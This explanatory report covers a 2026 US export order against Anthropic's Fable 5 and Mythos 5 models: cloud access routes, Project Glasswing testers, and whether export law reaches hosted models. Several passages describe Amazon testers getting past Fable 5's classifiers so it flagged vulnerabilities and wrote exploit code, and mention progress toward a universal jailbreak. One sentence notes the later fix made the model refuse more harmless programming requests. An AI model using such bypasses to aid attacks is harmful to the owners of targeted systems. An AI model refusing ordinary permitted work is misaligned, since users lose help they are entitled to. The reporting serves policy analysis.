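# Enforcing a government restriction on a frontier AI model across its developer, customers and testers

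## What a restriction on an AI model has to reach

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Most people use one through an app or their employer's software, which sends their requests to a computer in a data centre. Governments have started to restrict particular models on national security grounds. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, not to supply its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners without a licence. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, but some organisations that had been testing an earlier preview kept access to that preview.

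That order went to one company, but by then people were using the models through many others. Any such restriction faces this practical difficulty, because the government writes to the developer, while many of the users are customers of other companies.

### Weights and hosted access

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights, which are the values the model learned in training. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the weights and the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations the numbers go into) together make up the entire working model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it, and the developer cannot turn that copy off.

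Anthropic sells its customers hosted access to these models. A user sends a piece of text, called a prompt, over the internet and gets a reply, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. Other companies build the models into their own products through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts and receive replies without a person typing.

Whoever runs a hosted model can cut off all its users at once, because every prompt has to be processed on their machines. Enforcing a restriction on the weights requires finding every copy. The two cases overlap in practice, because some companies that sell hosted access hold their own copy of the model.

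### The routes to a model

Customers can get Claude directly from Anthropic, through a subscription or an API key, or through companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out computing and also offer models from a catalogue. The company that bills the customer does not always run the model. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced that Fable 5 was available through both Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the model, and Claude Platform on AWS. The second uses an AWS login and an AWS bill, but Anthropic runs the model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. Microsoft's customers likewise pay through the Azure Marketplace for a service that Anthropic operates, on either company's infrastructure, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Google runs Claude itself, as Anthropic's *Availability by model provider* records.

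| Route to Claude | Whose account the customer uses | Who runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app or Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | AWS | Anthropic |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft | Anthropic, on Azure or on its own infrastructure |

Access to a model through its developer's own platform is controlled separately from access through cloud platforms. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reported that when the government lifted its controls, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platform immediately and promised to restore it on the big cloud platforms "as quickly as possible".

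Besides the platforms, a restriction has to reach business customers that build the model into other products and systems. Anthropic's website shows its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) next to two partnership announcements that give an idea of the scale. Tata Consultancy Services is giving Claude to 50,000 of its staff in 56 countries and building Claude-powered products for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. DXC Technology, another large IT services company, is integrating Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A bank clerk using such a system may not know which model it runs on or which company developed that model.

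A reseller sells access that another company provides, and it may hold only the customer's name and contract. The nearest legal term is probably "distributor", which the EU AI Act's *Article 3* uses for anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who makes an AI system available on the European market.

Early testers get a model before or outside its general release, on special terms. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups with this kind of access: governments, independent evaluators who test a model's safety and security, and cybersecurity defenders who use it to find vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic's programme for defenders is Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through it in early June.

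Testers make a restriction harder to draft because they may hold a version of the model that was never on sale, under another name or with fewer safeguards. They may also have several roles in the supply chain at once. Google and Microsoft, for example, both test Mythos and offer Claude to their own cloud customers.

### One prompt, followed through

An insurance company in Chicago might use claims software from an outside vendor that gets its model through Bedrock. A claims handler there might paste in a medical report and ask for a summary.

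The insurer controls the first step because it decides who has a login, and its personnel files show whether the handler is a US citizen. The vendor controls the second step, in which its software adds instructions and a model identifier to the handler's request. The identifier might be a fixed name, an alias for the latest version, or the first entry in a list of models, with the others as fallbacks if one fails. The handler would not normally see any of this. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check these settings after the June order and to look for internal tools and autonomous agents that call the model without a person logging in.

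The request then reaches AWS, most likely under the vendor's credentials rather than the handler's, and AWS checks what that account may do. For Fable 5, according to AWS's *Data retention*, the customer must also have agreed to let AWS keep prompts and replies and have people review them. Without that setting, the request fails with an error.

If the request passes, a copy of the model inside AWS produces the summary. According to AWS's *Data protection*, that copy is in a "Model Deployment Account". AWS keeps one such account per developer in each region where Bedrock operates and copies the developer's software into it. AWS staff own and operate these accounts. The developer has no access to them, so it cannot see the logs, prompts or replies. The summary returns through the vendor's software, which may reformat or store it, and appears on the handler's screen. AWS keeps the prompt and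 the reply for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic.

A bar on foreigners would be hard to apply to this arrangement. The insurer knows the handler's nationality, the vendor picks the model, and AWS runs it, but the order is addressed to Anthropic, which took no part in the exchange in this example. If the vendor moved to Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic would run the model but still wouldn't know who the handler is. This largely explains why the company shut the models off for everybody instead of trying to sort users by nationality.

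### Four kinds of restriction

People use "ban", "withdrawal" and "recall" loosely. In June, Anthropic complained of "recalling a commercial model", although the order was narrower than a recall. The distinction matters because the terms differ in how far a restriction extends beyond the developer to its customers and testers.

A ban on new supply stops a product from reaching anyone who does not already have it. For an AI model, this could mean no launch, or no new accounts while existing users keep using it.

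In the EU AI Act, a withdrawal is any step meant to stop further supply of a system that importers or distributors already have. Distributors have to stop supplying it too, but customers who already have the system keep it.

A recall goes after those customers. Under the same Act it covers returning a system to its provider, taking it out of service, or "disabling the use" of it. (The Act wrote both definitions for AI systems, meaning finished products, and defines general-purpose models separately, but the distinction carries over well enough.)

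A restriction can bar certain users from a product while leaving it on sale to others. The June order did this. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* stresses that it "did not order a general public shutdown"; Anthropic chose to comply by shutting the models down. The government can also write such a bar as a list of permitted users. Its letter of 26 June let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again and kept the licence requirement for everyone else, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

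These categories come from physical goods and are hard to apply to hosted access. If a regulator stops the sale of a toy, people keep the toys they already have until someone recalls them. A subscriber to a hosted model has no copy to keep, and it is unclear whether her next prompt is continued use of something she already has or a new act of supply. If it is new supply, a withdrawal alone has the effect of a recall, but if it is continued use, a withdrawal might not affect current subscribers at all. An order that doesn't specify which applies can be read either way. The distinction still holds fully for weights, since stopping further supply doesn't affect a copy on a customer's own disk.

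The bar on certain users also differs from the other restrictions because a company must know who is making a request in order to enforce it, whereas the others require the company to know which model it is serving.

### Licences, foreign persons and deemed exports

The June order used the vocabulary of export control, so a few of its terms are needed from here on.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter to apply for an export licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, according to the text reproduced in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). An export licence is permission to export something or carry out another regulated activity. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs most US controls on civilian technology. A re-export is a shipment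 from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a transfer from one party to another within a foreign country.

A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a protected individual. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats "foreign national" as the same thing. A person's location doesn't matter. Tourists, students, visiting researchers and diplomats in the United States are all foreign persons, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, while refugees and people with political asylum are not. An American living in Paris is not a foreign person either. The term also covers foreign governments, international organisations, and companies that are neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there.

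A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. If a company in Seattle shows controlled source code to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India. The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same code to India. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, covers "technology" and source code but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs.

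That licence is slow to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) allow only one foreign person per application and call for a passport, a visa, a résumé and a plan for keeping the technology from anyone without permission. This process might suit a laboratory with three foreign engineers, but it is hard to imagine applying it to the users of a chatbot. Lawyers also dispute whether a chatbot's reply releases any "technology".

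### Three questions about any order

A name is an unreliable way to identify a model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, an alias can point to either, and a preview may be a close relative of both. An order that lists names is easy to follow but misses any model not listed. One that describes a level of capability catches more, but leaves the company to guess which models reach that level. An order's reach also depends on whether it stops only sales, or testing and the developer's internal work as well. Rules can attach to a model rather than to a route of access. Anthropic does this with its "Covered Model" label, which AWS (2026) described at the launch of the later Fable 5.1 as carrying extra retention, safety review and access policies wherever the model is offered.

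European law has separate terms for the provider who develops a model, the distributor who passes a system on, the downstream provider who builds a model into a system, and the deployer who uses it, so a legislator can give each of them a duty. A restriction sent by letter to one company directly binds only that company. It affects others in the chain because the supply stops, or because a contract or a more general rule obliges them to act.

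Showing that everyone has obeyed a restriction requires checking every route to the model, and different companies hold the records. A developer's announcement that it has switched the model off is some evidence, and a failed login shows that one route is closed. On Bedrock, AWS has the service logs and the developer doesn't, and the text of prompts and replies for Fable 5 may be gone after 30 days. The business customer may be the only one who can say which of its tools called the model. Greenberg Traurig told companies to preserve internal records of when they suspended access and which model, if any, they used instead. That advice is sensible, but those records are written by the companies whose compliance is being checked.

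### Why contact is not a breach

Weekly calls between a tester's engineers and the developer a month after an order are, on their own, little evidence of a violation. The June letter required a licence to export or transfer two models, and a phone call does not transfer a model. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so its customers still had reason to send prompts, pay bills and report faults. Recalling a model also requires the developer to contact its customers and tell them to stop using it.

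Contact can still matter, because under the bureau's guidelines a company can release technology through "oral or written exchanges" or by letting a foreign person inspect an item that reveals it. A conversation about how a restricted model works inside, unlike one about an invoice, could therefore be a problem if the details count as controlled technology, even if nobody on the call can use the model.

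A developer that speaks weekly to a customer still running a restricted model will also find it hard to claim that it did not know. Under the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness that a circumstance is highly probable, and the authorities may infer knowledge from conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts.

Permitted and forbidden use look much alike from the outside. The same engineers use the same account and receive the same monthly bill, and the only difference may be the model identifier attached to each request. To tell them apart, an authority needs the record of which model answered, and for a customer on Bedrock it would have to ask AWS first.

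## The June 2026 order on Anthropic and who kept access

### Project Glasswing before the order

Anthropic released its first Mythos model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but never put it on general sale. The model can find unknown software flaws and combine several into a working attack without human guidance, so Anthropic gave it only to organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the first 12 members of Project Glasswing were American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft. About 40 more US software companies were later added in consultation with US security agencies.

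Foreign governments and companies wanted the model too. The administration approved Anthropic's list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos*, which draws on the Washington Post, those 50 already had access when officials heard about them. Herald Corp dates the expansion to 2 June and puts it at roughly 150 institutions in 15 countries. The 111 and the 50 add up to about that number, so they are probably the same group. With the earlier American members, they make up the roughly 200 organisations usually given as Glasswing's size.

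One of the new members was SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, which had invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Shortly after the expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to end the carrier's access, and Anthropic did so immediately, according to WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* (2026). The government did not threaten export controls at the time. The exact date of the request is uncertain. WIRED's sources place it in early June, while a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan on or before 18 June that it had come "several weeks ago".

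Officials suspected the carrier, SK Telecom, of ties to China, which it denied. The public evidence is thin for SK Telecom itself. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* found that it had about $1.9 million of Chinese revenue in 2024 and seven employees in China. It also keeps a small investment in a joint venture it formed with state-owned China Unicom in 2004. Its parent, SK Group, has much larger Chinese interests in semiconductors and energy. But SK hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, joined Glasswing in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no request to cut it off. Anthropic continued to do business with SK Telecom despite the suspicions, and named it among its local partners when it opened an office in Seoul on 17 June.

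The government had got one organisation cut off just by asking, without a licence requirement or a letter. Such a request can work when the developer keeps the list of users and wants to stay on good terms with the government. But according to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the longer list and the Korean carrier's place on it hurt the security agencies' trust in Anthropic. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

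### Fable 5 and Amazon's report

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted in Mythos 5. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training on its answers. When a classifier detects one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. These safeguards were therefore the main difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell openly.

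Accounts differ on whether the government objected to the launch beforehand. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had given notice of the date several times and heard no objection. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. But an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both sides' accounts could be true if the official meant the talks of 12 June, three days after the launch.

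Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 that week. They found that suitably worded prompts could get the model to point out software vulnerabilities, despite safeguards meant to keep it from looking for them, and Amazon told Anthropic. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

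The finding reached the White House on Thursday 11 June, when Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass and, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources, also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including other developers'. Axios reported that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

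### The letter and the shutdown

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. The models were still running when the deadline passed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and users had lost access by about 10 pm.

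On the phone, officials wanted the models gone for everybody, but the letter required Anthropic to hold a licence before supplying either model to any other country, or to a foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees. The letter did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans in the United States. Green-card holders and refugees in the country could have kept using the models too, although Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that the order limited them to US citizens.

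Anthropic disabled both models for all users anyway. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". By the end of the evening, the complete takedown that officials had wanted at lunchtime was in place, although nobody had put that demand in writing.

The reason is very strong for Fable 5, which Anthropic had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is a little weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic had chosen each organisation that used it and could have asked each one who its users were. But an American company such as Cisco can have many engineers who are not American, and Anthropic could hardly have checked the users at every organisation in one evening, with criminal penalties for mistakes.

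Formally this was an "is-informed" letter, the notice by which the Bureau of Industry and Security tells one company that it now needs a licence. The requirement had no end date and would last until the bureau sent another letter changing or cancelling it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). (Whether export law reaches the use of a hosted model at all is disputed.)

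Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy of his letter. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The two accounts are compatible, because Lutnick identified the risk without explaining how the models might reach such users or why he thought they would.

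Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by that Sunday, but the talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order, as the Harvard Law Review notes. Both models were still off on 25 June. The next day, the government let named organisations use Mythos 5 again.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, a technology investor who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. In posts on X quoted in American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*, he wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the bypass and that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused and the government reluctantly issued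 the order. Sacks found it hard to see how anyone could deny that a bypass "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" was serious.

Other officials gave a reason that depended less on this bypass. One told Axios the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Officials did not see other companies' models as the same kind of threat, because none had passed the level Mythos set. On this view, the order gave defenders time to prepare, and the bypass showed that Fable 5's safeguards could not be relied on to do the same.

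Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre. In that account, he did not describe what the evaluation had found. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order and said they did not need to.

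Anthropic argued that the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing. In its 12 June statement, it said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. It later tested this and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models.

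Anthropic also argued that such bypasses are to be expected. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous one has to look very innocent to get through. A bypass may let through only requests within this safety margin, and Anthropic said Amazon's finding was of this kind. It contrasted this with a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities at once and which no tester had yet achieved.

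Many security specialists agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, founder of the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with its contents. She thought the researchers had asked for the kind of help that people defending software need every day. An open letter organised by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. About 100 security professionals had signed it by 15 June, according to *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026). Some of them worked for Nvidia and Google, which are Glasswing members and had their own reasons for wanting the models back.

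Kahn makes a point in each side's favour. An attacker could use the same technique to find weaknesses in code, since a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. But the technique did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos alarming, which was linking several flaws into a whole attack by itself.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic asked how much this one bypass added to what an attacker could already do, and its tests suggest very little. Those tests are the most concrete evidence in the dispute, although Anthropic ran them itself and Amazon's report is not public. The officials seem to have been asking how far to trust the safeguards on a model that was dangerous without them, and even a minor bypass within days of launch is relevant to that. Anthropic's launch post had disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal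 jailbreak in brief testing, and the company expected that someone would probably find one eventually.

Anthropic replied that no developer can rule out every bypass, so a standard of this kind would stop nearly all new releases. That is a fair objection to the standard, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe. The officials' wider worry was also reasonable, but they published nothing that would let outsiders judge how large the danger was. The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of what Amazon had found.

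The later fix somewhat weakens both sides' claims. Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the problem, yet by 30 June Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Sacks was right that a fix was possible, but it took over two weeks rather than the 90 minutes the government had offered. The classifier also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

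### Who kept Mythos Preview

Early coverage, such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), gave the impression that Mythos had become completely unavailable. The confusion is understandable, since people used "Mythos" for the April preview, the June model and the whole family.

On 19 June Bloomberg reported that some Glasswing members still had access to Mythos Preview. Two members, the network equipment maker Cisco and the industrial systems security company Dragos, confirmed this, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Anthropic declined to comment to Bloomberg.

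| Model | Released | Intended users | Named in the June order | Status after 12 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 9 June | General public | Yes | Off for everyone |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing members | Yes | Off for everyone |
| Mythos Preview | April | Glasswing members | No | Still on for some members |

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, fared worse. After a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, Anthropic had invited the European Commission to arrange access for the agency. The EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Before the order, ENISA and Anthropic had arranged to meet again on 18 June, according to *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic on Thursday, EU Commission says*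 (Landauro, 2026). The next day ENISA learned that it would not get access. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* lists the agency among the members that lost access, but it seems to have had only an invitation. Anthropic gave it access to Mythos 5 in September, according to *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026).

Anthropic has not explained how it decided which members kept the preview, and the number that did is unknown. In the confirmed cases, two American companies kept access and one European agency did not. The Next Web concluded that this pattern followed the export order rather than any judgement of merit, and that the order had left Anthropic a good deal of discretion. But these three cases are a small sample from about 200 organisations.

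South Korea might have offered a better test, because it had several members. Why Times, a Korean site, reported that all of them lost access within ten days of SK Telecom's announcement on 4 June that it had joined, but the report does not make clear which model they lost. If it was the preview, Anthropic was applying the order's distinction between Americans and foreigners to a model that the order did not name. But they may have lost only Mythos 5, if they had already moved to it after Anthropic began offering it to every preview user on 9 June. Why Times also counts ENISA as a full member, which makes its account of the membership hard to rely on.

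Chance may also have affected which members kept access. A member that upgraded promptly on 9 June might have had no access on 13 June, while one that was slower to upgrade still had a working preview. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would produce differences between members without anyone deciding who deserved access.

It is also unknown whether foreign employees of the American members went on using the preview. Cisco and Dragos confirmed that they had access as companies, but that doesn't establish which employees used it. Some large firms restrict Claude by location. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cut off their staff in Hong Kong, reportedly because of Anthropic's terms of use. Such a rule would not affect a foreign engineer working in California, but the June order would have covered her if she had been using Mythos 5.

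### A loophole, or a model outside the order?

The letter's wording most likely did not cover Mythos Preview. The Harvard Law Review quotes it as imposing the licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", and Mythos Preview is neither. In the sentence telling Anthropic to apply for a licence, as News Times reproduces it, Lutnick wrote of "the Mythos or Fable models". This reads more naturally as shorthand for the two models he had named in full, though on its own the phrase could include the preview. Anthropic, which faced criminal penalties if it guessed wrong, evidently read it as shorthand.

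The argument that the preview's omission from the letter was a loophole rests on the order's purpose. Lutnick feared that foreign military intelligence would get hold of the models' abilities, and the preview has most of them. Anthropic told users in June that they would find Mythos 5 "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" the preview in most cases, so a spy inside a Glasswing member would have lost little when Mythos 5 became unavailable. An administration official also told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. By that standard, the letter should have covered the preview.

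The omission is stranger because, according to Albergotti's source, the White House acted partly on a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Before 9 June the preview was the only Mythos model that Glasswing members had, so if the suspected access took place in the spring, the order did not cover the model involved. In Nolan's account, the suspicion was that a group had used the bypass Amazon found, which would suggest that the model was Fable 5. Anthropic says that the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass and the export controls.

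The government's earlier involvement with the preview helps explain why the letter left it out. Officials had been consulted about its early users and had approved 111 of the later ones, and the US government was itself a user. Fable 5 was a much larger and newer problem because almost anyone with an account could use it. This explanation is weaker for the 50 or so organisations that Anthropic added to the preview without asking, and it does not explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which went to the same kind of vetted organisation. Officials had only an afternoon between the failed ultimatum and the letter, so they may simply have listed the two products that had launched that week.

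"Loophole" also suggests that somebody used a gap to escape a rule, and nothing public shows that Cisco or Dragos did. They kept a model they already had. Even if Lutnick had named the preview, both companies could lawfully have kept using it through their American staff in the United States, because the licence requirement covered only foreign persons and supply to other countries. Naming it would have affected their foreign employees, their offices abroad and members based in other countries, and these are the users about whom least is known.

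The omission is better described as a drafting gap, because the two products officials listed did not cover all of the danger they described. Officials could have closed the gap at any time with a second letter or a request like the one that ended SK Telecom's access.

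## Whether export law covers use of a hosted model

A second letter naming Mythos Preview would have closed the gap in the wording, but it would have rested on the same disputed legal claim as the first. Export controls apply when something passes from one person or country to another. When a clerk in Paris sends a prompt to a model in Virginia, the model stays in Virginia and sends back text. If that exchange is not an export, the Commerce Department had no power under these rules to demand a licence for it, and Anthropic could have kept serving most of its foreign users. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending laws on the transfer of technology to the mere use of it.

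### How an is-informed letter works

An American exporter normally works out for itself whether it needs a licence, by looking up the product on a public control list and checking the customer and the destination. With an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security instead tells one company directly that it needs a licence, and the requirement takes effect at once. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out that this avoids the delay of the public notice and comment period that a new regulation would need. His *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest early account of the government's possible arguments.

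The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letters concern exports to particular parties that may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and broader public restrictions often follow. Unlike a typical letter, which deals with a physical product and a known buyer, the June letter covered two hosted models and every foreigner.

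The order's central sentence, as reproduced by News Times, required a licence for any export or transfer of the models, including any "deemed export or deemed re-export". According to Cyber Security News, this covered sending a model to, between or within foreign countries and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. Typing a question into a chatbot is not obviously either of these, so the order covered ordinary use only if such use counts as sending or releasing the model.

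### The two authorities in the letter

Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, section 744.22 of the export rules, is meant to keep American goods and technology away from foreign military intelligence. Paragraph (b) lets the bureau tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports" because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence users. The paragraph covers any item under the bureau's jurisdiction, even one not on the control list. That was useful to the department because the list had no working entry for AI models. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added model weights to the list, but the Trump administration stopped enforcing it.

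The regulation fits the order badly in other ways. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with a further group that includes Iran and North Korea. The letter also covered people from countries not on that list, such as Canadians and Danes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreign person on the basis of that concern.

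The government's best reply is probably that the model's output could be diverted. The regulation covers the risk that an item will end up with military intelligence, even if the first recipient does not work for it. Anyone with a Fable 5 account in Copenhagen could pass its output to somebody in Moscow. But the same could happen with an account in Ohio, which the letter did not restrict. It is also hard to describe supply to all foreigners everywhere as "specific exports".

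The choice of regulation also affected Anthropic's chances of getting a licence, because the bureau reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for a shipment that might reach Russian military intelligence, but under the June order it would also have applied to a request to serve a hospital in Toronto.

The statute is section 4817 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It requires the President to set up a regular process in which the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, among others, identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security, according to govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The process must include public notice and comment. The Commerce Secretary then sets controls on those technologies. Under (b)(1), the provision Lutnick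 cited, these can include "interim controls", such as informing a person that a licence is required, according to the same govinfo text.

Congress therefore did approve of is-informed letters for new technologies, but it is doubtful whether the department may send one before the first stage has taken place. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for three days, which left no time for public comment on them in particular. The department could reply that it had already identified some wider class of AI technology, or that interim controls exist for cases too urgent for the full process. The statute's wording favours requiring the first stage, since it ties the controls, including interim ones, to technology "identified" under that stage. Kessler, the head of the bureau, may have been right that other departments did not need to review the order itself, but the statute does give them a role in identifying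 the technology.

Even if both authorities are sound, they cover only exports, re-exports and transfers. They apply to the use of a hosted model only if that use counts as one of the three.

### Is a reply a "release"?

For a foreign person inside the United States, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) gave that word its current meaning, which requires the foreign person to learn something about the technology from the controlled item. As the Harvard Law Review quotes the bureau, "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is "potential access" to technology, because it does not reveal anything. A factory visitor who studies a machine closely enough to learn how to build one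 may have received a release of technology, while a visitor who only walks past it probably has not.

Someone who asks Fable 5 to fix a spreadsheet is closer to the first visitor. The reply contains a formula and perhaps an explanation, but nothing about the weights, architecture or source code. For this reason, the Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat the exchange as a release of the model's technology.

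The object-code exclusion supports the same conclusion. A company can give a compiled program to a foreign engineer in its American office without making a deemed export, even though she can then run it whenever she likes. A user of a hosted model gets much less than that, so it would be odd if the law required a licence for sending questions to a program when it requires none for giving her a copy.

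The exclusion does not cover users abroad, because sending a compiled program out of the country is an ordinary export of software. But the government still has to identify what was sent to those users, since the model itself stayed in the data centre. The bureau has considered that situation before.

### The cloud-computing opinions

The Bureau of Industry and Security sometimes answers a company's question about the rules in an advisory opinion. Three of these opinions deal with cloud computing and were still on the bureau's website in August 2026, according to its *Advisory Opinions*.

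In the earliest opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) considered companies that rent out computing power. It decided that the service is not subject to the export rules, because the provider does not send the user any goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask about the user's nationality. The same department's June letter, however, made its restriction depend on each user's nationality.

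According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bureau concluded in its 2011 opinion that a cloud provider does not need deemed-export licences for its own foreign IT workers who have access to customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. Not everyone was convinced. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) compared the bureau's two attempts at addressing cloud computing to battles with no clear victor.

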